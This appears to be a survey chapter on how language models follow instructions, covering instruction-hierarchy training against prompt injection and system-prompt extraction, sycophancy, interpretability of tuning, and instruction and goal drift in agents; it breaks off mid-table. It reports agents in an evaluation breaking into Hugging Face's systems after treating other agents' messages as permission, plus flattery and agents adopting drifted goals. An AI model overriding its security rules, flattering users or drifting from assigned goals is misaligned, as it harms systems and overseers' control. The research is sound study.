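A reward for following instructions doesn't determine which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the sources of text. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user and tool output. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe how a model should apply this order. The system message limits the acceptable responses, and each lower source may narrow them further. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave no acceptable response. For example, if the system message says to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

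OpenAI says the hierarchy is meant to improve security by stopping users from persuading a model to break its safety rules or reveal its system prompt. It is also meant to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. To train for this, Guo and colleagues gave the model simple high-priority instructions that a program could check. A second model wrote conflicting low-priority messages, tested them on the model in training, and revised them until they worked or it ran out of attempts. Some tasks rewarded the model for granting harmless requests that looked forbidden, so it couldn't earn full reward by refusing everything.

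GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These losses are small, but they affect the qualities that preference training is supposed to improve.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, trained models on a stranger kind of conflict. In their example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message tells it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. The right response puts the user's message inside the tags unchanged, so the model has to treat an instruction as text to work on. Training on about 9,500 such examples raised the share of normal performance that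 models kept during a conflict by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. The tests used different kinds of conflict from those in the training.

They cite a 2026 incident as their reason for the work. OpenAI agents in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and some of them had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

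*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, is the most detailed recent measurement. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user over instructions in tool output 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The conflicts caused most of these failures, since the same models passed 96.6% and 98.3%, respectively, of comparable tasks without a conflict.

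The averages combine very different results for different kinds of instruction. When the system prompt banned all tool calls and the user's request called for one, models obeyed the ban 53.2% of the time. They resisted instructions in tool output to change the form of the answer, such as its language, in 49.8% of cases, and instructions to disclose information in 80.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool output. Each test had a single user message, so the results provide little evidence about long runs.

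High scores on such tests also don't guarantee that a model will keep the goal in its system prompt. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then used a user message to tell them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini pursued profit in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did, although McCauley and colleagues scored it at 91.3% for following the system prompt over the user. McCauley's system prompts mostly set limits on the model's behaviour, while the user message in Menon's test changed the goal. A model might reasonably treat that as a change the user is entitled to make.

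Guo and colleagues' priority order doesn't include the model's own earlier messages. A note the model wrote gets the lowest priority if it comes back as tool output, but the same priority as a person's request if it comes back under the user tag.

### What multi-turn and agent training rewards

In InstructGPT's reward training, the model received one prompt and wrote one response, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The model was therefore not rewarded for asking a question that would have led to a better answer two messages later, unless the contractors liked the question itself.

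Pyatkin and colleagues extended their reward to short conversations. The user sets a task, the assistant answers, and the user asks for a new version that meets a constraint. The program scores only the new version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.8% on IFBench's single requests after training on a mixture of single requests and such conversations, compared with 45.9% after training on single requests alone. On IFBench's conversations, it scored 72.9% after the mixed training and 71.7% after training on single requests alone. The training thus rewards the model for revising an earlier assistant turn, but only after a user has asked for the revision.

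In agent training, a response can include many tool calls. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) trains an agent that works on images. After a supervised stage covering tool sequences and error recovery, it rewards the use of necessary tools and useful strategies, and penalises tricks that raise the score without doing the job. When the score depends only on the final result, training raises the probability of everything the model wrote before a good result, whether or not it helped. This includes plans and notes to itself, which supervised examples may never have contained.

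All of these methods begin with a task because they need something to score against, such as a constraint for a checking program or a request for a rubric. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. So it seems likely that training rarely rewards a model for choosing something to do when nobody has asked for anything. This is an inference from how the rewards work, since developers don't publish every task they train on, and some developers may well include open-ended ones.

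The same inference applies to stopping, with some qualifications. Ending a reply affects the reward, because the end token is part of the response and an answer that runs on too long can score badly. Refusing can also earn a reward, as in the PIN example. But for a model to learn that a run has nothing left to do, doing nothing more would have to earn the best score in some training runs. Scoring usually discourages this. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, which is a test and not a training set, an empty final message counts as a failure regardless of what the agent did before it. So when a harness calls the model again after the work is finished, doing nothing more is a response that training has probably seldom scored.

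### Why approval can favour agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when they are wrong. The usual explanation is that the people who compare responses tend to prefer agreement, so a reward model trained on their choices gives it a higher reward, and the assistant learns to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines this amplification.

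The formula for the best possible model shows how training could amplify a mild preference. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time. The reward model's scores for the two responses then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the starting model agrees half the time and β is 1, the tuned model will agree 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose agreement. With a β of 0.5 it will agree 69% of the time, and with a β of 0.1, 98%. These numbers are invented, but any β below 1 amplifies the raters' preference.

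In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. But a model could learn to flatter before its preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after objections, takes the user's side on a matter of opinion, and flatters people who ask for advice. The table gives the rates in per cent.

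| Test | Model | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
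| Flatters when giving advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Supervised tuning had a much larger effect on flattery and, in most cases, on opinions. The biggest rise after supervised tuning was in OLMo's opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, and it followed a stage that rewards answers a program can check, not answers people approve of. The usual explanation accounts for at most a small part of the effect in these models. Approval may still have had an indirect influence if the supervised examples include responses from models that had preference training. The three models are also small, so a commercial assistant with far more preference training could behave differently.

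*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why studies of this question disagree. A user's suggestion changes a model's answer only if its influence exceeds that answer's lead over the suggested one. If a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's wrong answer 20%, the lead is ln(60/20), or 1.1. If a tuned model gives them 95% and 2%, the lead is ln(95/2), or 3.9. A suggestion that reduces each lead by 2 changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, so a tuned model can look less sycophantic simply because it is more confident.

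Yao and colleagues measured lead and influence separately in 13 versions of open models. Every base model shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This fits the earlier finding that base models go along with false beliefs about as often as tuned ones. But when a user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every tuned version changed its answer more often than its base model did, at every level of confidence. When the objection named another answer, most tuned models dropped high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

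Yang's base models, by contrast, abandoned many correct answers, perhaps because they faced as many as four objections written by GPT-5.5, some with arguments and citations. The final models still dropped correct answers at rates of 43% to 68%, although the objections in the user's turn came from another language model.

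## What instruction tuning changes inside the network

All the training described so far changes a model's weights. When a developer publishes both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, researchers can run the two on the same text and compare what happens inside them. The response-tuning experiments suggested that base models can already match answers to requests. If so, the two versions should use mostly the same parts of the network to do it.

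### How attention carries an instruction to the reply

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, roughly 30 in a small model. The model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and each layer updates these vectors. Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward network updates each token's vector from that vector alone, and the attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. An instruction can therefore affect the reply only through attention heads.

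To update one token, a head computes a score for that token and for every token before it. The score sⱼ measures how well a vector made from the current token (the query) matches a vector made from token j (the key). The head then turns the scores into attention weights:

weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here exp(s) means eˢ, and the sum covers every token that has a score. Finally, the head makes a third vector from each token (the value), multiplies it by the token's attention weight, and adds the results to the current token's vector. The weights that produce queries, keys and values don't change after training, but the model computes new attention weights for every text.

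If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the second score to 2 changes the weights to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The weights add up to 1, so a head can give more weight to an instruction only by giving less to other text.

A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token affected the answer, because later layers may barely use the information the head copied from it. Changing part of the model and observing the result gives stronger evidence than measuring attention alone.

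### Where base and tuned models differ

In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared the base model LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna, two models tuned from it. They gave each model plain sentences from science articles, then the same sentences after an instruction such as "Please translate this sentence into German:". In every layer, they measured how much the instruction changed the attention weights among the sentence's own words.

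The instruction changed attention in the early layers of all three models. In the deeper layers, which are closer to the output, the effect shrank in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. Replacing the instruction with five random words did not produce this difference. So LLaMA already processed a sentence differently after an instruction, and tuning extended that difference deeper into the network.

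Tuning changed little else about attention. Gao and colleagues also compared base and tuned models on the same sentences. They used the difference between two nearly identical versions of Vicuna as a baseline, and only the Vicuna with 13 billion weights differed from its base model by more than that. These figures are averages over all the heads in a layer, so a large change in a few heads might not show up.

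Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B with a different method. In both the base and tuned models, they recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt, where a reply would begin, and found the other prompts with the most similar vectors. They then compared these neighbours between the two models. The neighbours matched well at every depth for ordinary web text, but much less in the later layers for prompts from IFEval, the test of explicit constraints.

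Another approach is to measure how much each word of the prompt affects the response. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, defined the importance of prompt token n for response token m as

I(n, m) = p(yₘ | the text so far) − p(yₘ | the text so far without token n)

They estimated this difference from the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. They then combined the values for each prompt word into a density, which is higher when the word affects many words of the response.

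On three sets of requests, the instruction's words had a density of 1.23 to 1.62 when Vicuna followed the request, and 0.89 to 1.28 when it didn't. Density was also higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets, by 0.17 to 0.29. Densities for individual requests varied by about 0.5 around their average, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Wu and colleagues measured each model on its own responses, and density was low when Vicuna failed, so LLaMA's lower density may partly reflect its own failures to answer.

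They also examined the heads' trained weights for associations between words. In LLaMA's first eight layers, tuning strengthened the associations of instruction verbs, such as "write" and "classify", in 66% of the heads where those associations changed. For ordinary verbs the figure was 50%, so gains and losses were equally common. The two kinds of verb did not differ reliably in the last eight layers.

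This can be consistent with the finding that tuning has its main effect in later layers. Every layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a small change in how an early layer treats the word "write" can grow as it passes through the network. Wu and colleagues also found that the heads' word associations as a whole had changed more in deeper layers. Early layers may learn to pick out the words of an instruction, and later layers to use them to produce the reply, but none of these studies tested this directly.

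The feed-forward networks changed much less. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT label the main patterns stored in them. The share suited to writing tasks rose from 51.5% in LLaMA to 53.5% in Vicuna, while the share suited to translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%.

### Instructions and examples use mostly different heads

A user can get a country's capital by writing "Map a country to its capital city", or by listing a few countries with their capitals and ending on a new country. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether the two kinds of prompt work through the same attention heads. They used a method called function vectors, which has three steps when the prompt is an instruction:

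1. Run the model on prompts where the instruction leads to the right answer, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Replace the instruction with text that doesn't describe the task. Then set one head's output to its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Pick the 20 heads that raise it most across many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is that task's function vector.

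The researchers then gave the model only the new country, without an instruction, and added the function vector to its internal state a third of the way through the layers. Across about 50 simple tasks, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so one vector could replace much of the instruction.

When they repeated the procedure with examples, they got a mostly different list of heads. The two lists of 20 shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Since these models have 672 and 1,024 heads, two random lists would share less than one head on average. The overlap was the same in the base and tuned versions of each model.

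Instruction tuning mainly changed how models respond to instructions. Function vectors extracted from examples worked in both base and tuned models, while those extracted from instructions worked much better in tuned models. Davidson and colleagues compared four published stages of OLMo 2 and found that supervised tuning and preference training each made the instruction vectors more effective, while the final stage, reward training, added little.

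They also took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose almost to the level that the vectors had produced in the tuned versions. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly hurt performance. Where the transfer worked, the base model could evidently do the task once it had the vector, but it was worse than the tuned model at producing such a vector from the words of an instruction.

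The small overlap between the lists doesn't prove that instructions and examples have separate mechanisms. The effect of an instruction was spread over more heads than the effect of examples, so a list of 20 heads leaves out more of it. The tasks were also simple, such as naming a capital or an antonym, and a longer request might involve other heads.

### The same heads before and after tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B, on prompts that contradict what a model learned in pretraining. One prompt reads "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", and the model can continue with "basketball" or the true answer. The study used at least 764 such prompts for each model.

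They scored each head by how far a small change in its output would move the model from one answer to the other, and listed the most influential heads in each version. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, if two lists of ten share nine heads, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82.

The overlap in important heads between the base and tuned versions was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. The researchers had decided in advance that a value above 0.6 would mean that the same heads still mattered, and one below 0.3 that tuning had brought in new ones. Qwen was right at the upper threshold, but it scored 0.82 when they compared only the top ten heads. The connections between heads and other parts of the network overlapped less, at 0.61 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma.

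To check that these heads influenced the answer, Pandere and colleagues suppressed the five that most favoured the answer in the prompt. This reduced how often the base models repeated the false answer by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. The drop was 10 to 34 points in the tuned versions, which already repeated it less often. Suppressing five random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing.

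Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning "gates" the existing heads, changing how strongly they contribute without replacing them. There is good evidence that the same heads matter, but it is less clear what changed in them. The researchers rated each head from −1 (favours only the remembered answer) to +1 (favours only the answer in the prompt). Tuning moved the average rating by less than 0.05 in every model, and in Qwen the shift was toward the prompt. The models' answers changed far more, so much of the cause may lie in parts of the network that feed these heads or use their output.

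### Following an instruction is different from believing the prompt

The tuned models repeated the false answer much less often than the base models did, even though their training teaches them to do what the prompt asks. In a second test, the researchers expanded the false sentence into a short passage with invented evidence, and the difference almost disappeared. The table shows how often each version gave the false answer, in per cent.

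| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The sentence about Messi claims that something is true but doesn't ask the model to do anything, so a model that completes the next sentence with his real sport hasn't disobeyed an instruction. If a user wrote "Assume that Messi plays basketball" and then asked for his sport, following the instruction would mean answering "basketball". Tuning can make a model both more likely to do what a request asks and less likely to repeat an unsupported claim, since the example answers and the rewards generally favour true statements.

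Repetition may also explain part of the result. When a text repeats the beginning of a sentence word for word, the same ending usually follows. A base model may write "basketball" for that reason, which would not be much like believing a claim. *Automatic or Controlled?* describes the effect of tuning on repeated material as a shift from automatic to controlled processing, which would fit with less copying of this kind.

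Pandere and colleagues attribute the result of the second test to the passages' coherence and evidence. But the passages also contained the false answer three to five times, compared with once in the short prompts, and the passages ended with a question and the word "Answer". Any of these differences could have raised the rate.

The tuned models also received all these prompts as bare text, without the role tags of their chat templates, so the figures don't show how an assistant would react to a false statement in a user's message. In chat tests of sycophancy, tuned models often gave up correct answers when a user objected. Unlike a plain statement, an objection invites the model to answer again, so a tuned model could give in to objections and still resist short false statements.

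### Raising the attention on an instruction

If instructions affect the reply through attention, increasing the attention they receive should make a model comply more often. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method, InstABoost, doesn't change the trained weights. While the model is running, it adds a constant B to the attention score sⱼ of every instruction token, in every head and layer. This multiplies exp(sⱼ) for those tokens by M = eᴮ.

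If a head gives the instruction 10% of its attention, M = 3 raises that share to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. M = 19 raises it to 68%, and the share left for the rest of the text, including the user's question, drops from 90% to 32%.

The researchers compared this with two older methods. PASTA multiplies exp(sⱼ) by 0.01 for all tokens outside the instruction, in selected heads. SpotLight works on every head, but it raises the instruction's scores only when the instruction's share of attention is below a chosen target, and the increase grows with the shortfall. The table gives the percentage of responses that met each task's criterion.

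| Method | Adopting a persona | Expressing an emotion | Answering questions | Avoiding toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0 | 4.3 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Instruction only | 86.0 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

The instruction alone accounts for most of the improvement. Extra attention to the instruction clearly helped with emotions, where InstABoost added 19 points and SpotLight added 23. The gain on personas was smaller and less certain. On questions and toxic text, none of the three methods beat the plain instruction, although the differences were within the margin of error.

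These methods can make a model ignore the user's question. In one test, the instruction was to express sadness, and the user asked the model how it defined art. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the model gave a sad answer about art. With a target of 0.4, it wrote about its sadness and never answered. A second language model, which rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency and relevance, gave this one a 0 for relevance. With InstABoost, raising M from 3 to 19 lowered the fluency rating from 2 to 1, but the response still got a 2 for relevance.

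Guardieiro and colleagues explain this trade-off with a simplified model in which each layer applies if-then rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the text. If m instruction rules and k other rules apply at a given step, the boost multiplies the force needed to override the instruction by about

(mM + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, nine others and M = 11, this factor is 20/10, so the instruction is about twice as hard to override. But the boost also weakens the nine other rules, which may include the details of the user's question.

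The experiments show that attention to an instruction influences whether a tuned model follows it. They don't show that tuning works by increasing that attention, because they used models that were already tuned. A base model with boosted attention to the instruction might still continue with another request. Tuning is also unlikely to be a simple boost in attention, because Gao and colleagues found that it barely changes the general pattern of attention.

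### Why these results may not hold for frontier models

All the comparisons of base and tuned versions described here used models with 1 to 13 billion weights. Researchers need access to a model's weights to examine its heads, and Wu and colleagues note that their methods may not be fully effective on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a frontier model uses the same heads as its base version, or whether it would resist a short false statement as the small models did.

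Frontier models also go through much more reward training, including long agent tasks. The last stage of OLMo 2's training had little effect on function vectors, but that was one short stage in a model with seven billion weights. Mixing instructions into pretraining would also make the comparison with a base model less clear, as in the response-tuning experiments.

Pandere and colleagues expect tools for steering or monitoring a base model to work on its tuned version too, because the same heads matter in both. Davidson and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, but it tested transfer in the opposite direction, from tuned models to base models, and the transfer failed in the Llama-3.2 models. A developer would still have to test each tool on the tuned model itself. The tests would also need to include long conversations, because these studies used mostly short, single prompts and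 couldn't measure whether attention to a system prompt lasts through a long dialogue.

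## How the whole context sets each next token, and why early instructions fade

As a reply grows, the words already in it can affect what comes next as much as the request does, and sometimes more. Over a long run, the model's own turns and the messages it receives can outweigh the instructions at the top of the context.

### How the opening of a reply steers the rest

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured where tuning changes a reply. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer a request by greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

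Across 1,000 requests, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In one answer, these tokens included "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's size. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Vicuna and the instruction-tuned Mistral model differed from their base models in much the same way.

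The two models disagreed most at the start of a reply. Lin and colleagues measured the disagreement partly by KL divergence, which for two distributions p and q over the next token w is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and large when p gives a high probability to tokens that q makes unlikely. It fell as the answers grew longer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

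The base model was continuing the chat model's words, and an answer that has begun well is easy to continue. When a question was followed by only "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could answer it fluently. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' explanation that tuning mainly makes a model likely to begin an answer. Part of the later agreement might have occurred anyway, since the next token usually gets easier to predict as a text grows.

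Tuning can have a large effect even when it changes a small share of tokens. At 7.8%, a 200-token reply contains about 16 changed tokens, and one of them may determine whether the reply opens with "Here" or with "I cannot".

Text in the context can even produce much of the effect of tuning. Lin and colleagues put a system prompt and three sample exchanges, in the style of a polite assistant, before each request. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or outperformed the tuned versions in their evaluation.

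*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how many ways a reply could still go by its branching factor, defined as e raised to the average entropy per token. This is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. A model with two equally likely choices at every step has a branching factor of 2 and could write ten tokens in 1,024 ways. With a factor of 1.2, the effective number would be about six. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, tuning sharply concentrates probability early in a response. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the concentration extends to later positions, and repeated samples differ less. A tuned model's opening words therefore leave few likely continuations, and in an agent the finished reply becomes part of the input to the next one.

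### Two explanations for fading instructions

Instruction drift is when a model gradually stops following an instruction, such as one to reply in French. The instruction is still in the context window, word for word, so drift is different from losing an instruction because a summary left it out. The two main explanations are dilution and evidence from the transcript.

Dilution follows from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose an instruction has 50 tokens, and a head gives each of them 20 times the weight of any other token. In a context of 500 tokens, the instruction's share of the attention is

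(50 × 20) / (50 × 20 + 450) = 69%

The share is 17% in a context of 5,000 tokens and 2% in one of 50,000. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a real attention head.

A trained head need not behave this way, because it computes the factor of 20 from the text. The factor grows exponentially with the difference in attention scores, so a factor of 20 requires the instruction's tokens to score 3.0 higher than the others. Keeping 69% of the attention on them in the 50,000-token context would take a factor of 2,220, which requires a difference of only 7.7. A head can achieve this by giving very low scores to text unrelated to the instruction. The instruction can also influence later tokens indirectly. When a model writes a French sentence because it was told to, the vectors for that sentence contain information from the instruction, and later tokens can get it from those vectors.

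The other explanation is that the transcript provides evidence of how this assistant behaves. In most text, people carry on as they have begun, so a model trained to predict text will expect an assistant that has ignored an instruction for several turns to ignore it again. Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this. Suppose the instruction alone makes compliance 99 times as likely as deviation, and each deviating turn is twice as likely from an assistant that ignores the instruction as from one that follows it. After n such turns, the odds of compliance are

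99 / 2ⁿ to 1

After six deviating turns, the odds still favor compliance at about 1.5 to 1. After seven they are 0.8 to 1, so another deviation is more likely than compliance, and after ten they are 0.1 to 1. This example is also illustrative, since the likelihood ratio of 2 is invented and real turns would differ in how much evidence they provide.

If dilution is the cause, any long text should weaken an instruction. If the transcript instead acts as evidence, its content should matter more than its length. A hundred turns that follow the instruction would make the next one more likely to follow it, while a few that don't could override the instruction even if it appeared only a page earlier. This second explanation needs another cause for the first deviation, such as pressure from a user or an ordinary mistake. But it does predict self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when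 its context contains its own earlier errors.

### Drift within eight rounds

An early experiment found drift in short conversations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. Each copy received the other's replies as user messages.

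Li and colleagues tested the French-speaking copy at a given round by replacing the message it had received with a fixed question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. A program then computed the probability that the answer was in French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts with similar tests and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs.

Compliance fell gradually over the eight rounds. The copy being tested also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, though it had seen only the messages written under that prompt. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions more reliably, but its score still dropped by 10%.

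Li and colleagues then tracked one attention head in Llama-2-7B through 12 conversations. The share of its attention on the system prompt dropped sharply between turns but hardly changed while the model wrote a reply. Under simple dilution, the share would have fallen with every new token, regardless of who wrote it. The system prompt also received more attention in the chat version than in the base version, so post-training seems to have offset some of the decline.

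They explain the pattern with a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward networks. Its generated tokens have vectors that stay within a narrow range of directions set by the system prompt, while a user's messages can introduce new directions that draw attention away. In the experiment, the "user" was another copy of the same model with a different system prompt. Having the same weights on both sides therefore didn't prevent the drift, although the simplified transformer might suggest that an agent reading only its own output would hardly drift.

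To counter the decline, the researchers developed split-softmax. If π is the share of attention on the system prompt, the method replaces it with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 2% becomes 14%, and a share of 69% becomes 83%. Split-softmax therefore increases the share by the largest factor when the instruction has lost the most attention, whereas InstABoost, the attention method described earlier, multiplies the instruction's weights by a constant.

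The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the researchers compared them at settings that caused similar drops in score. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other two. It worked best early in the conversation, while repeating the prompt worked best later. Classifier-free guidance was very effective in the first round, but its advantage didn't last.

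More attention to the system prompt evidently reduces drift, but that doesn't prove that lost attention causes drift, because extra weight on an instruction could offset many other influences. Li and colleagues present the causal link as a hypothesis. Dilution also can't fully explain why one copy adopted the other's instruction. Weaker attention to "reply in French" could explain a return to English, but a joyful tone must have come from the messages in the transcript.

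### Separating distance from example

Goal drift is the same problem in an agent, which gradually departs from the goal it received at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the simulated stock market that Menon and colleagues later used. The agent manages a fund, and its system prompt gives it a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter, it receives news and prices and decides what to buy and sell.

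The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's purchases with those it made without any pressure. If it spent 80% of its budget on stocks that suited the goal when there was no pressure and 60% in the test run, its drift score was 0.2. A second score counted unsuitable stocks that it failed to sell.

Some runs included emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal without ordering the agent to change. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The researchers then added sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one, which nearly eliminated the drift even though the pressure and run length were the same.

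In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund met a stated condition, and then to return to reducing emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and at worst failed to sell a few of the old ones. In general, the agents were worse at selling unsuitable stocks than at choosing suitable ones to buy.

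A longer profit phase puts more text between the system prompt and the decision, but it also adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues separated these effects with two experiments, both with pressure toward profit in the final phase:

- **Distance without examples.** They replaced the whole profit phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than in the original runs for every model, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell unsuitable stocks.
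- **Examples without the goal.** They kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random characters. Drift increased as the number of these replies grew, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected.

The first result is strong evidence against a simple effect of distance but weaker evidence against dilution. An attention head can easily give little weight to one token repeated thousands of times, which would be harder with 90,000 tokens of market news and trades. The second experiment shows that agents copy a pattern in the transcript even when it is nonsense. But an agent that replies with random characters has stopped using its tools, which the score also counts as drift, even though the agent hasn't adopted the goal of making profit. Most of the correlations between the models' results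 in the two settings weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive".

In a third experiment, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued the other's transcript from the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less with Claude's transcript than with its own. Claude bought unsuitable stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's transcript, which it had never done with its own. Most of these differences weren't significant either, and Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini with either transcript. So both the transcript and the model seem to affect drift.

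During the profit phase, these agents were following the system prompt, which had told them to pursue profit. Their purchases still seem to have made further purchases of the same kind more likely. So a pattern in the transcript may influence an agent even after the instruction it correctly followed has expired.

### Agents that adopt another agent's drift

By 2026, ordinary pressure had little effect on newer models in this simulation. Menon and colleagues gave them the goal of profit and exposed them to 30 quarters of pressure to reduce emissions. None of the newer models drifted beyond small fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini still did.

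They then gave each newer model a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had it continue for ten more. Many of the models that had resisted the pressure now drifted, although the system prompt still gave profit as the goal. In another test, a model followed the profit goal for 15 quarters, and the researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without adding a message about the change. The table compares these results with those of the earlier priority test, where the goal was profit in the system prompt and low emissions in a user message.

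| Model | Continuing GPT-4o mini's transcript | Goal changed after its own 15 quarters | System prompt against user |
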